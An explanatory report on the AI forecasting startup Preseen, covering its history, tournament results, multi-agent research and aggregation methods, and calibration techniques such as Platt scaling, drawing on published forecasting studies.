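# Preseen's AI forecasting system, from the Metaculus Cup to live markets

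## What Preseen is and what a forecasting AI does

Preseen is a San Francisco company that makes AI software for forecasting world events. A customer enters a question with a deadline, and the software returns a probability about fifteen minutes later and updates it as events unfold. The fifteen-minute figure comes from *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay announcing that the investment firm South Park Commons had led Preseen's seed round, the company's first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors.

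Most of the questions concern politics, economics and markets, but some cover other subjects. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) links to Preseen forecasts on whether the NASDAQ will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030 and on whether the Golden State Valkyries would win the 2026 WNBA Finals. According to *What Preseen does*, a summary in the software directory NeuronFeed, an answer can also be a number, or a range of possible numbers with a probability for each, and forecasts are refreshed on schedules ranging from daily to monthly. If that is right, a forecast on the monthly schedule could stay out of date for weeks after important news. The product was in closed beta with a waiting list when the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote about it in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026. Agarwal mentions pilots at several financial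 firms.

### Two founders and three company names

Theo Summer and Veniamin Veselovsky came to forecasting separately. Summer worked in software. By Agarwal's account, he built a forecasting tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, then threw it away after deciding that its arithmetic errors made it worthless. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, so the date can't be quite right unless Summer had early access. In 2025 he rebuilt the tool on newer models, won a fall tournament for forecasting bots with it, and quit his job.

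Veselovsky was a PhD student at Princeton working on large language models, after earlier research in Toronto, Switzerland and Germany. He dropped out to start a company called Rid with Benedikt Stroebl, another Princeton PhD student. Y Combinator, an accelerator that invests in groups of startups, took Rid into its Summer 2025 batch. According to Y Combinator's page on Rid, the company helped people sell used goods by text message. The owner sent a photo, and AI agents researched the item, listed it, haggled with buyers and arranged the pickup. The service was at first available only in the San Francisco Bay Area.

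A second Y Combinator entry, *Chestnut Forty*, has the same batch and founding year but a new business, "the AI forecasting company for global macro events." It no longer lists Stroebl, and Veselovsky is the only founder and employee. A searchable copy of the accelerator's directory has the same tagline and batch under the name *Preseen*. These entries appear to describe one company that changed its name twice and switched businesses once.

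Preseen must have switched from its resale service to forecasting during the Y Combinator summer or soon after. Agarwal writes that the company had been collecting feedback on its forecasts since fall 2025, and that by December its data pipelines, which Veselovsky had spent months building, had picked up unusual Russian flight activity.

Agarwal does not say when he and Summer became partners. He writes that Summer's trading on the Kalshi prediction market, which reportedly turned $35 into about $1.9 million, happened "before any of this was a company." His essay of July 30, 2026, describes a firm with two founders. The name Preseen was in use by early July, when Alexander wrote about it. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the bot tournaments, lists two bots with "Preseen" in their names on its leaderboard for January to April 2026, but they may well have been renamed later. The leaderboard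 comes from an analysis published in September, which gives former names for several of Metaculus's own bots. The founders most likely became partners and chose the name between fall 2025 and the start of July 2026.

Agarwal doesn't give the size of the seed round either. When he announced the round, the company was looking for its first engineer and first salesperson.

### Who the information comes from

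Nearly all public information about how Preseen works internally comes from people with a stake in the company. Agarwal invested in it and says so ("that is why I wrote the check"). His essay is the fullest description of the system, but it also promotes the company and ends with recruiting notices. South Park Commons, which invested in Preseen, reprints the essay on its page about the company, *Preseen*.

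De Neufville calls Preseen "the AI forecasting company I've been working with." He knows the subject well, and in 2025 he argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He is also more willing than Agarwal to list faults in forecasting agents. They fail to read some web pages that people can read, they are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning, and they sometimes misapply probability. His earlier skepticism and his openness about these faults make him more credible than most collaborators, but his work with Preseen could still bias him.

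Alexander is a more independent source. He discloses no tie to the company, and he published Preseen's answers to his own questions. But his account of the Kalshi trading comes from the founder who did it. Unlike these sources, Metaculus collects the forecasts before the events happen and scores them itself. As a result, the public evidence on Preseen's accuracy is much stronger than the evidence on what produces that accuracy.

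### From a question to a probability

In early 2026, Metaculus asked bots whether OpenAI would file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before March 15, 2026. An S-1 is the document a company files to register its shares for a first public sale. The question is a useful example for explaining the terms used below.

A question *resolves* when someone settles it as yes, no or a number, under rules written in advance. How forecasters read those rules can greatly affect their probabilities. For example, American companies can submit a draft S-1 confidentially, weeks or months before the public version. Two forecasters who read the rules differently on whether a confidential draft counts could agree about everything OpenAI was going to do and still give very different probabilities. When Alexander asked a human forecaster whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040,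 she answered 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording.

Suppose that in January a forecaster puts the chance of a filing at 60%. Whether or not the filing happens, that one outcome can't show that 60% was a bad number. Many forecasts together can be checked for *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of all the events to which the forecaster gives 60%, about 60% should occur. Even with 100 unrelated events at 60%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could see anywhere from about 50 to 70 of them occur by chance. Agarwal says calibration has to be measured over hundreds of resolved questions.

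Calibration alone isn't enough, though. If 35% of a site's questions usually resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 35% to every question will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. A skilled forecaster moves away from the average in the right direction, and tournament scores reward that as well.

Now put a market next to the forecast. An *event contract* on the S-1 question would pay $1 if OpenAI filed in time and nothing if it didn't. If the contract sells for 40 cents, the market is in effect giving the filing a 40% chance. The forecaster at 60% sees a bargain. Buying at 40 cents means a 60% chance of gaining 60 cents and a 40% chance of losing 40, which averages out to a profit of 20 cents per contract before fees:

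0.60 × $0.60 − 0.40 × $0.40 = $0.20

Traders call the gap between their own probability and the market's their *edge*, here 20 percentage points. It helps the trader only if the 60% is closer to the truth than the 40%. If the market's estimate is more accurate, the trade will probably lose money.

### What the software adds to the model

A *base model* is a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, without any forecasting software around it. Metaculus tests something close to this by giving many models the same prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview, and includes the question, some background, the resolution rules, the date and a summary of recent news. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes.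 The prompt also tells the model to lean toward the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. The model ends its reply with a probability.

This procedure is sensible for the S-1 question, but it depends heavily on the news summary, and the model gets only one pass at it. Agarwal calls an unaided language model a poor forecaster because its knowledge of the world dates from its training, it picks up the slant of whatever it reads, and it will state a number confidently without any basis.

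A *scaffold* is the software that companies like Preseen build around the base model to deal with this. It directs the research, gives the model tools, repeats the work in several separate runs and computes the final figure. Alexander watched one work when he put his question about colds to FutureSearch, a competitor of Preseen's. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of the model with narrower assignments) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Preseen's answer to the same question was 8.8%. Both figures fall within the human forecaster's range, which is mildly reassuring, but all three forecasts could still be wrong, and the answer won't be known until 2040.

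Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold is equivalent to about nine months of progress in base models, so a well-built forecasting system today performs like the plain models of nine months from now. Several people in the field told him that this was too low. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the specialized systems' lead at only about six months. These estimates are loose and don't show whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

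One of Metaculus's single-prompt bots won its bot tournament in early 2025. The best of them came 14th that fall and 18th in spring 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. Metaculus also surveyed the makers of outside bots, and the ten best-placed who replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final predictions. Preseen was very probably among them, since Metaculus requires prize winners to answer the survey. If so, its advantage over an ordinary chatbot has to come from the scaffold and the data the scaffold gives the model, because its rivals can use the same models.

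### Metaculus and its human benchmark

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation that has been collecting forecasts for 12 years. Its page *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions. FutureEval, its tournament series for bots, uses questions like the S-1 one and hides the human forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

The human standard for forecasting is the *superforecaster*, a person with a measured record of forecasting far better than most participants. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the word familiar, and startups and journalists now also apply it to software, as in "AI superforecaster." Metaculus hires ten proven forecasters, whom it calls Pro Forecasters, to answer some of the same questions as the bots. Agarwal conceded in July that people still had an edge over the machines, but that edge has become small. *FutureEval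 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the Pros ahead of the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

### Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut

Preseen competes on Metaculus with two bots, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut. Both finished in the top ten of 173 bots in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, which Wilson (2026) analyzed for Metaculus in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Chestnut also competed in that summer's Metaculus Cup, where bots and people share a leaderboard.

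Very little is public about how Atlas and Chestnut differ. Metaculus passed on a description of GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring tournament, from its maker, including the search services it calls, but gives no similar description of Atlas or Chestnut. One guess, based only on the name's similarity to Chestnut Forty, is that Chestnut is a system Veselovsky started before Summer arrived, and that Atlas is Summer's system or a joint successor.

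In the data, the two bots differ only in how many questions they answered. Dividing their total scores by their averages shows that Atlas answered 290 of the 297 scored questions and Chestnut answered 228. Of the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, Atlas answered 97 and Chestnut 71. It isn't clear from the scores whether Chestnut started late, broke down for a while or skipped certain kinds of question. Their average scores on the questions they answered were almost identical, at 18.25 points for Atlas and 18.26 for Chestnut. Atlas finished higher because Metaculus ranks bots by total score.

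## How the system gathers evidence and combines its agents' estimates

To make a forecast, Preseen's software collects data, has separate agents work on the records, reconciles their estimates into one probability, and updates that probability later. This outline comes from Agarwal, Preseen's investor, who gives few details and no measurements. The measurements below come mostly from the AIA Forecaster, a comparable system that researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater built and tested part by part. Preseen's system may differ from it in important ways.

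### Collecting the data

Preseen's programs visit thousands of sources in advance, whereas a chatbot usually starts its research with a web search. The programs convert what they find into a common format so that an agent can compare this month's figure with last month's. Agarwal lists country APIs (interfaces that let software request data directly), satellite imagery, procurement records, diplomatic flight patterns and enrollments at international schools. NeuronFeed adds markets, government data and scientific registries.

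Agarwal doesn't explain how any of these would enter a forecast, but it's easy to guess why they would be useful. A government's tenders may show that it is buying field hospitals before any minister mentions it. If enrollment at an international school drops suddenly, embassies and foreign companies may be sending families home. But these signals are ambiguous, since a school can also lose pupils when one large employer closes its local office.

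Agarwal reports only one success for the data pipelines. In December 2025, they flagged unusual Russian flight activity "before it showed up anywhere you could read." He doesn't say where the planes were going, which forecast the flights affected, or what happened next. He also doesn't say how many other alerts led to nothing, and software that monitors thousands of sources will often find something odd. The episode is some evidence that Preseen collects unusual data, but very weak evidence that the data improve its forecasts.

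De Neufville, who works with Preseen, gives two more ordinary examples from Metaculus questions. Preseen's agent interpreted Amharic election results in PDFs from the National Election Board of Ethiopia, and it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel schedule. These documents were public, but few forecasters know Amharic, and few would follow Vatican newsletters for one question.

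De Neufville thinks this diligence is the main advantage of AI forecasters. He writes that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. People often fall back on judgment because the proper analysis would take too long, whereas an agent can look up how often similar things have happened for almost every part of a forecast. He doesn't report how accurate the Ethiopian and Vatican forecasts were.

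### How much research improves a forecast

Preseen hasn't published a comparison of its forecasts with and without its data. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, published one for the Bridgewater system. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

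A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting systems. Without search, the system scored 0.1230 (lower is better). When the model wrote three search queries in advance and couldn't search again after seeing the results, the score improved to 0.1174 with the better of two search services and to only 0.1217 with the other. When the agents could read results and decide what to search for next, the score with the better service was 0.1140.

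Even these small differences matter. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues calculate that an improvement of 0.010 is equivalent to a 50-point advantage on one question in every 25. Their study, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, comes from Preseen's competitor FutureSearch.

When a forecasting system is tested on past questions, its searches can reveal the answers. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information on a company's shares as of July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, with little effect on the scores. They also ran a test that ruled out leaks, using prediction market questions that hadn't resolved yet.

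Of those questions, 64 closed within days. On these, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search is much worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. The model's knowledge was more than a year old by then, and it apparently made confident forecasts from outdated information. The sample is small, but the gap is probably too wide to be luck. Most of Preseen's questions concern current politics and markets, so this test resembles its work more closely than the ForecastBench test does.

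Some recent models also forecast better when they do their own research. Liptay and colleagues ran agents on 1,417 questions from late 2025, using a frozen copy of the web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 when it did its own research and 0.153 when it relied on summaries prepared earlier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same either way, with 0.143 from its own research and 0.141 from the summaries.

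Simple searches seem to help less. Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and different search setups. The bot using the news service AskNews scored higher than the one with no research, but their margins of error overlapped. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, Metaculus' survey of bot makers from the same season, found that bots that scraped web pages tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), as did bots whose makers had worked more on research than on reasoning. Neither result was statistically significant once Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. Still, these results are consistent with Preseen's decision to spend months on data collection.

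### Why Preseen runs several agents

Agarwal writes that Preseen forces "genuine independence between lines of reasoning" by running separate agents against primary records. The purpose is to let their errors cancel. Suppose that each agent's estimate has a random error with variance s², and that the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

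Variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows what remains of one agent's error variance after averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance. If one agent is typically off by 10 percentage points, the combined estimate of five agents will be off by about 6 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and by about 9.2 if the correlation is 0.8. At 0.8, even a thousand agents would barely improve on five. A company whose agents' errors are that correlated should make the agents more different from one another before it pays for more of them.

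Primary records can make agents less likely to share the same mistakes. If ten news articles repeat one wire story, five agents that read those articles will share any mistake in the story. An agent that reads an election board's results and another that reads court filings are more likely to make different mistakes. But it isn't clear whether Preseen gives each agent different records or lets them all read the same ones. If they all read the same documents, "separate" may mean only that they don't see each other's work.

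Agents that share a base model are likely to share errors. They have the same training data and cutoff date. They tend to write similar search queries, so they tend to find the same pages. If the wording of a question misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others. Their runs still differ somewhat, because a language model's output is partly random and a different early search can lead an agent to different evidence.

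Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that another model had found difficult. All eight runs were on the wrong side of 50% on 89 questions and on the right side on 36, and the runs split on the other 75. This is much more agreement than independent errors would produce. Some of the 89 were probably not mistakes, since an event with a true probability of 20% will sometimes happen, and a good forecaster will then look wrong in every run.

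Using different base models seems to help. Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of a system built on OpenAI's o3 alone, which improved the score by about 0.004, from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Liptay and colleagues averaged two Opus runs, one Gemini run and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The individual runs scored 0.130, 0.130, 0.141 and 0.152, an average of 0.138, and their combined forecast scored 0.125.

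That is a gain of 0.013, about three times as large, from fewer runs. With the Brier score, the gain over the members' average score depends only on how much their forecasts differ, so the mixed group's forecasts must have differed more. The two studies used different questions and software, so the comparison is rough. But the combined forecast also beat Opus, the best of the four, even though two members were clearly weaker.

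In the Metaculus survey, by contrast, bots that combined several models did slightly worse than the rest (a correlation of −0.10), as did bots that averaged forecasts at all (−0.19). Both correlations could easily be due to chance, and the bots differed in many other ways. The two experiments deserve more weight because they compared combined and single forecasts on the same questions.

The formula also assumes that the agents are equally good, but adding cheap, weak agents to a good panel can make it worse. When Metaculus pooled the forecasts of the best two to ten bots in spring 2026, the pools did better than the top bot alone, but the pool of all 173 bots did clearly worse than these small pools. Wilson found the same pattern for the summer. The ten best bots together came within 0.26 points of the Pro Forecasters, while all 274 bots together trailed them by 12.08.

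Giving the agents different jobs is another way to get different lines of reasoning. FutureSearch has published a pipeline for forecasting Kalshi markets that uses six research agents per question. They cover the current state of affairs, base rates, key factors, expert opinion, the case for yes and the case for no. Gemini then makes one forecast from the research, Claude Opus makes two, and the system takes the median of the three. The whole process costs about 60 cents a question.

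Many bot makers are skeptical of such designs. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, a collection of 37 answers to the Metaculus survey, lists "Simplicity beats complexity" as its first theme, and the makers who hold this view warn that extra roles and "clever" structure do harm. Few of them can run controlled tests, so this is mostly opinion from experience.

### Reconciling the estimates

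Agarwal says Preseen reconciles its agents' estimates "the way you would aggregate a panel of analysts." This could mean anything from taking an average to having another agent read all the arguments and decide. The choice matters because some more sophisticated methods do worse than a plain average.

Alur and colleagues first tried simple ways of combining the forecasts from ten runs per question. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142, so the three methods performed practically the same.

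They then asked a language model to combine the ten forecasts. When it had to pick the best one, it scored 0.1191, hardly better than a single run. It scored 0.1168 when it could read the forecasts and write its own, which was still worse than the plain average. The model's written reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers. Unusual forecasts often come with striking arguments, and these apparently influenced the model too much.

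A third version worked better, scoring 0.1125. This supervisor agent looks for points on which the ten agents disagree, runs new searches to settle them, and gives a revised forecast with its confidence in the revision. The system uses the revised forecast if that confidence is high and otherwise keeps the average.

The OpenAI S-1 question shows where a supervisor could be useful. One agent might answer 80% because it counts a confidential draft as a filing, while another answers 30% because it counts only a public filing. Their average, 55%, would be wrong under either reading of the rules. A supervisor that checks the rules can discard the estimate that misreads them.

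| Change to the AIA Forecaster | Brier score before | Brier score after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents search freely, instead of no search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
| Average of ten runs, instead of one run | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor with its own searches, instead of a plain average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |

The supervisor's contribution is the least certain of the three. In a separate comparison, the single-run score was 0.1199 instead of 0.1182 only because the researchers had randomly drawn different runs. That difference is slightly larger than the supervisor's gain. The gain is small but may well be real, because averages of ten runs vary less than single runs.

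With a final statistical correction, the complete system scored 0.1076 on these questions, against 0.1110 for a group of superforecasters, a difference that could be due to chance. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, it scored 0.1258, against 0.1106 for the market's prices. Newer models have long since surpassed o3, and the relative benefits of search, averaging and supervision could differ with them.

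### Keeping a forecast up to date

Agarwal says Preseen's probability "keeps updating as the world moves," while NeuronFeed describes refreshes on a fixed schedule. Both could be true if the software refreshes on schedule and also after important news, but Preseen hasn't explained what triggers an update.

Monthly updates, for example, could have been too slow for a market that Alur and colleagues describe, on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On June 27, Elon Musk announced that the release would come just after July 4, and the market's probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. A forecast updated on June 26 and next due in late July would not have reflected the news until after the release.

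Frequently updated forecasts can also move without any news. The AIA Forecaster's gain from averaging runs implies that single runs on the same question typically varied by about 7 percentage points. Averages of ten runs would then typically differ by about 3 points from one refresh to the next, even if nothing had happened. If Preseen's system is similarly noisy, a change from 62% to 59% gives a customer little reason to think the odds have changed. It would help if Preseen listed the new evidence behind each update.

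### When forecasters agree

Preseen estimated an 8.8% chance that US colds will halve by 2040, close to FutureSearch's 7% and the human superforecaster's 5 to 10%. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* posed the question because some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections.

FutureSearch's agents gave a low estimate partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. The project's own plan put commercial products at least five to seven years away, which would leave little time for trials, approval and mass use. They also thought many people wouldn't bother with a regular nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The US doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate.

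These are good reasons for a low forecast, but any careful forecaster would probably find most of them, which is one reason the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The two AI systems may also have used similar base models and read many of the same pages, in which case their forecasts are closer to one opinion than two. If a promising vaccine were missing from the public record, all three forecasters would miss it.

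Even the outcome in 2040 won't do much to separate the two companies' forecasts. If colds don't halve, Preseen's Brier score on the question will be 0.008 and FutureSearch's 0.005. If they do, the scores will be 0.83 and 0.86.

The same article includes forecasts for a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. Preseen put the chance at 2.2%, more than twice FutureSearch's 1%, which is a large difference for someone deciding whether to fund work on such a treaty. Alexander supports the idea and didn't accept either number because he thought the question was too unlike the ones on which these systems have proved themselves. He more or less admits that this conclusion is convenient for a supporter, but neither company has a record on treaties of this kind that would refute it.

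### Errors in research and reasoning

JavaScript seems to be a common reason forecasting agents can't read a web page, according to de Neufville. On pages that depend on it, a script fills in the content inside the reader's browser, so a crawler that doesn't run the script may retrieve a heading and no data. Running more agents doesn't help if they all use the same crawler, because they will all miss the same page. The maker of GreeneiBot2, the bot that finished just ahead of Preseen-Atlas in the spring, told Metaculus that it takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question and has a model read the images. De Neufville expects faults of this kind to be relatively easy to fix.

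He considers the reasoning faults harder. They include overconfidence, misapplied probability and failing to make connections that other forecasters would make. He doesn't give examples, but Liptay and colleagues do. They had expert human forecasters review 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts, and the experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. Most of the others were reasonable forecasts that turned out badly.

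Some of the errors concerned probability. An agent would explain why the most extreme version of an event was unlikely, then lower the probability of milder versions too. It would also apply a historical rate rigidly even after something had disrupted the process behind it. In other cases, it reached an excellent forecast through its reasoning but then gave a more cautious number.

The agent missed a connection on a question about whether the lower house of Brazil's Congress would approve a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The bill had repeatedly been scheduled without a vote, and the agent gave it 30%. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and environmentalists in Congress were pressing for the bill as something to show the world. The house passed it 12 days before the summit opened. The agent had run 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure, and none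 of them mentioned the summit or the climate. In a second run, the agent came across COP30 and still answered only 35%. A stronger FutureSearch system that made the connection gave 70%.

On another question, the agent gave too much weight to a threat. Nigeria's university lecturers were on a two-week warning strike in October 2025, and the question was whether their union would call a new strike lasting at least a week. The union's president said the next strike would be "total" with "no going back." The agent answered 72%, and 75% in a second run. But at the same press conference, the president had also said the union would meet again before deciding. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. The union settled in December without another strike. The stronger system had given 30%, partly because the negotiations were making progress and the universities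 usually close for Christmas.

In both cases, averaging the two runs would have changed almost nothing, which illustrates the effect of highly correlated errors. The cases show that running the same model again can't be relied on to catch a bad argument, but not how common shared errors are, because the researchers kept only errors that appeared in both runs. The stronger system emphasized how its own forecast might turn out to be wrong in 38% of its explanations, compared with fewer than 10% of the Opus agent's.

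No one has published a similar review of Preseen's forecasts, so it isn't known how often its agents make these mistakes or whether its reconciliation step catches them.

### What Preseen hasn't disclosed

Preseen hasn't said how many agents work on a question, whether they use different models, how it divides the evidence among them, or what rule turns their estimates into one number. It also hasn't said whether its tournament bots run the same software as the product it sells.

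It is also unclear whether the agents see prediction market prices. NeuronFeed lists "markets" as a source, which might mean only stocks and bonds. In the AIA Forecaster's tests on 76 market questions, giving the system the market price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075 (lower is better). But using the price also makes a forecast less independent of the market, so a customer who wants to trade against the market would need to know how much of Preseen's number comes from the market itself.

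The base models may be the most important omission. Alur and colleagues ran several models through the same pipeline, without the supervisor, on the 1,610 harder questions. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.1485 and o3 scored 0.1242. That difference is larger than the combined gains from search, averaging and supervision, although those gains were measured on another set of questions. GPT-5, though newer than o3, did worse than it, scoring 0.1412.

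Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* concluded that among bots that all use strong models, the software around the model may matter more. That finding was about the fall 2025 tournament, which Preseen's bot won, by Agarwal's account. In the spring survey, however, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast was the feature most strongly linked to a bot's score. Preseen hasn't published a test of its base models on the same questions without its own data and agents, which would be needed to measure how much they contribute to its accuracy.

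## How forecasts are calibrated and improved from outcomes

Once a system has combined its agents' estimates into one number, it can correct that number for its past errors. If only 73% of the events it puts at 80% happen, it can report 73% instead. Agarwal calls Preseen's probabilities calibrated but doesn't explain how the company calibrates them. The most common method is Platt scaling. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster uses it as a final step, and Metaculus (2026) recommends it to bot makers in a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses.

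### Platt scaling

Platt scaling works on the logit of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.386. The method turns a raw probability p into a corrected probability p′ using two numbers, a and b:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

If p = 0.80 and a = 0, setting b = 0.7 gives a new logit of 0.970, or a probability of about 0.73, and setting b = 1.3 gives a logit of 1.802, or about 0.86. A value of b below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, which suits an overconfident system, and a value above 1 pushes them away from 50%, which suits an underconfident one. The number a moves every forecast in the same direction, which helps when a system's forecasts are too high or too low overall.

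To find a and b, a company takes its forecasts on resolved questions and picks the values that would have given the highest probability to what happened. Because there are only two numbers to estimate, a few hundred questions may be enough.

Calibration produces small but useful gains. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two tournaments, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The AIA Forecaster's final correction improved its score by about 0.005, slightly more than averaging ten runs did.

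The correction can also make a comparison unfair. Metaculus describes an earlier system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0999 on 177 questions before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the system beat it only after the correction, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts.

Platt scaling leaves forecasts in the same order as long as b is positive. It can't identify which of a system's 30% forecasts should have been 70%, so it wouldn't have fixed the forecast on Brazil's recycling bill, where the agent overlooked the climate summit.

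### How many resolved questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 independent events, and 80% is exactly right for all of them. The share that happens will still vary by chance, with a standard error of 4 percentage points:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 independent events an 80% chance, between 72 and 88 of them will happen about 95% of the time. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true only 75% of the time could easily get a result in that range. The standard error falls from 4 percentage points with 100 forecasts to 2 with 400 and 1 with 1,600.

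A tournament produces few forecasts of 80%. By Metaculus' count, 56% of the questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament were yes-or-no questions, or about 166 of the 297 scored. If a bot spread its forecasts on these evenly over ten ranges, each range would have about 17, and the standard error of the share that came true in the range around 80% would be almost 10 percentage points.

Calibration is harder to measure when questions are correlated. For example, one tournament question asked for the average US gasoline price in April 2026. An oil shock that changed the answer would also affect questions about crude oil, inflation and airline profits. If the outcomes of 100 events have a correlation of only 0.05 with one another, the standard error for 80% forecasts rises from 4 percentage points to almost 10, about the same as for 17 independent questions. Metaculus gives some related questions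 less weight for this reason.

Correlation between questions also rewards gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a forecaster that makes one bold bet across a whole benchmark. It does extremely well half the time and fails completely the other half, so it is much more likely to finish first than a calibrated forecaster.

### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

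In the spring tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.221. A forecaster who split the questions into two equal groups, gave 6% to one and 60% to the other, and was right about both rates would also have been perfectly calibrated, but with a better score of 0.148.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, raises a broader objection to calibration. Work from the 1990s showed that a procedure can make well-calibrated predictions without any information about what produces the events, by setting each forecast to offset the errors in earlier ones. Recht argues that the Brier score and similar measures can be gamed in the same way, so a good record doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the world.

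That seems right, but most customers would accept accurate forecasts without understanding. Recht's own method also begins by gathering as many variables as possible. A procedure that uses only past outcomes should still be less accurate than one that also uses the news, which is why Preseen's data collection would matter.

### BLF, a published system

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) is an example of how calibration fits into a complete forecasting system. It isn't Preseen's system, and nothing public indicates that Preseen works the same way. Kevin Murphy describes BLF in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), with enough detail to see what each part contributes.

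BLF keeps a "belief state," a short record with a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still to be investigated. At each step, up to a maximum of ten, the language model rewrites this record and chooses what to do next, such as searching, opening a page or submitting its forecast. Many other agents just add each new document to the text they have already collected.

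One test question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the "Gulf of America" before July 2025. All five runs started at 50%. One fell to 5% after the agent found search results indicating that attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 65% after it read that President Trump had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. The agent then found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which it expected would take years to update, and submitted 28%. The site didn't make the change in time. The other four runs missed the detail about the images, which was the most important fact, and averaging all five raised the forecast to 57%.

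BLF normally runs five times and averages the logits, which keeps confident forecasts more extreme than a plain average does. For example, 90% and 99% combine to 97% instead of 94.5%. It then applies a version of Platt scaling with an extra number, d, for each source of questions:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p) + d

Murphy calls this hierarchical calibration. The fitting procedure keeps each d small unless the data from that source justify a larger one. Separate corrections are useful because questions from some sources nearly always resolve the same way. Questions drawn from Wikipedia's list of vaccines, for instance, almost always resolve no, so forecasts near zero are right. A single correction that pulled every forecast toward 50% would make those forecasts less accurate.

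Murphy tested BLF on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half asked whether a statistic, such as a share price or a temperature, would rise. He used the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)). Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50. BLF scored 73.8, against 70.8 for Cassi, the best of the outside systems, and 69.9 for a method that used no language model and repeated the market price or the historical base rate. On the market questions alone, BLF scored 85.2 and the market price scored 81.5. No other system beat the market price by a statistically significant margin.

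The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the competitors had made their forecasts before the events, while Murphy ran BLF afterward with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model. But the newer model doesn't fully explain BLF's score. Gemini scored only 65.3 with a single prompt, the market prices and the base rates.

To see which parts mattered, Murphy changed them one at a time, starting from a version without market prices or calibration that scored 69.4.

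| Change to BLF | Effect on Brier index |
|---|---|
| No web search and no data tools | −5.6 |
| No web search | −4.6 |
| All searches at once instead of step by step | −3.8 |
| No belief state | −3.0 |
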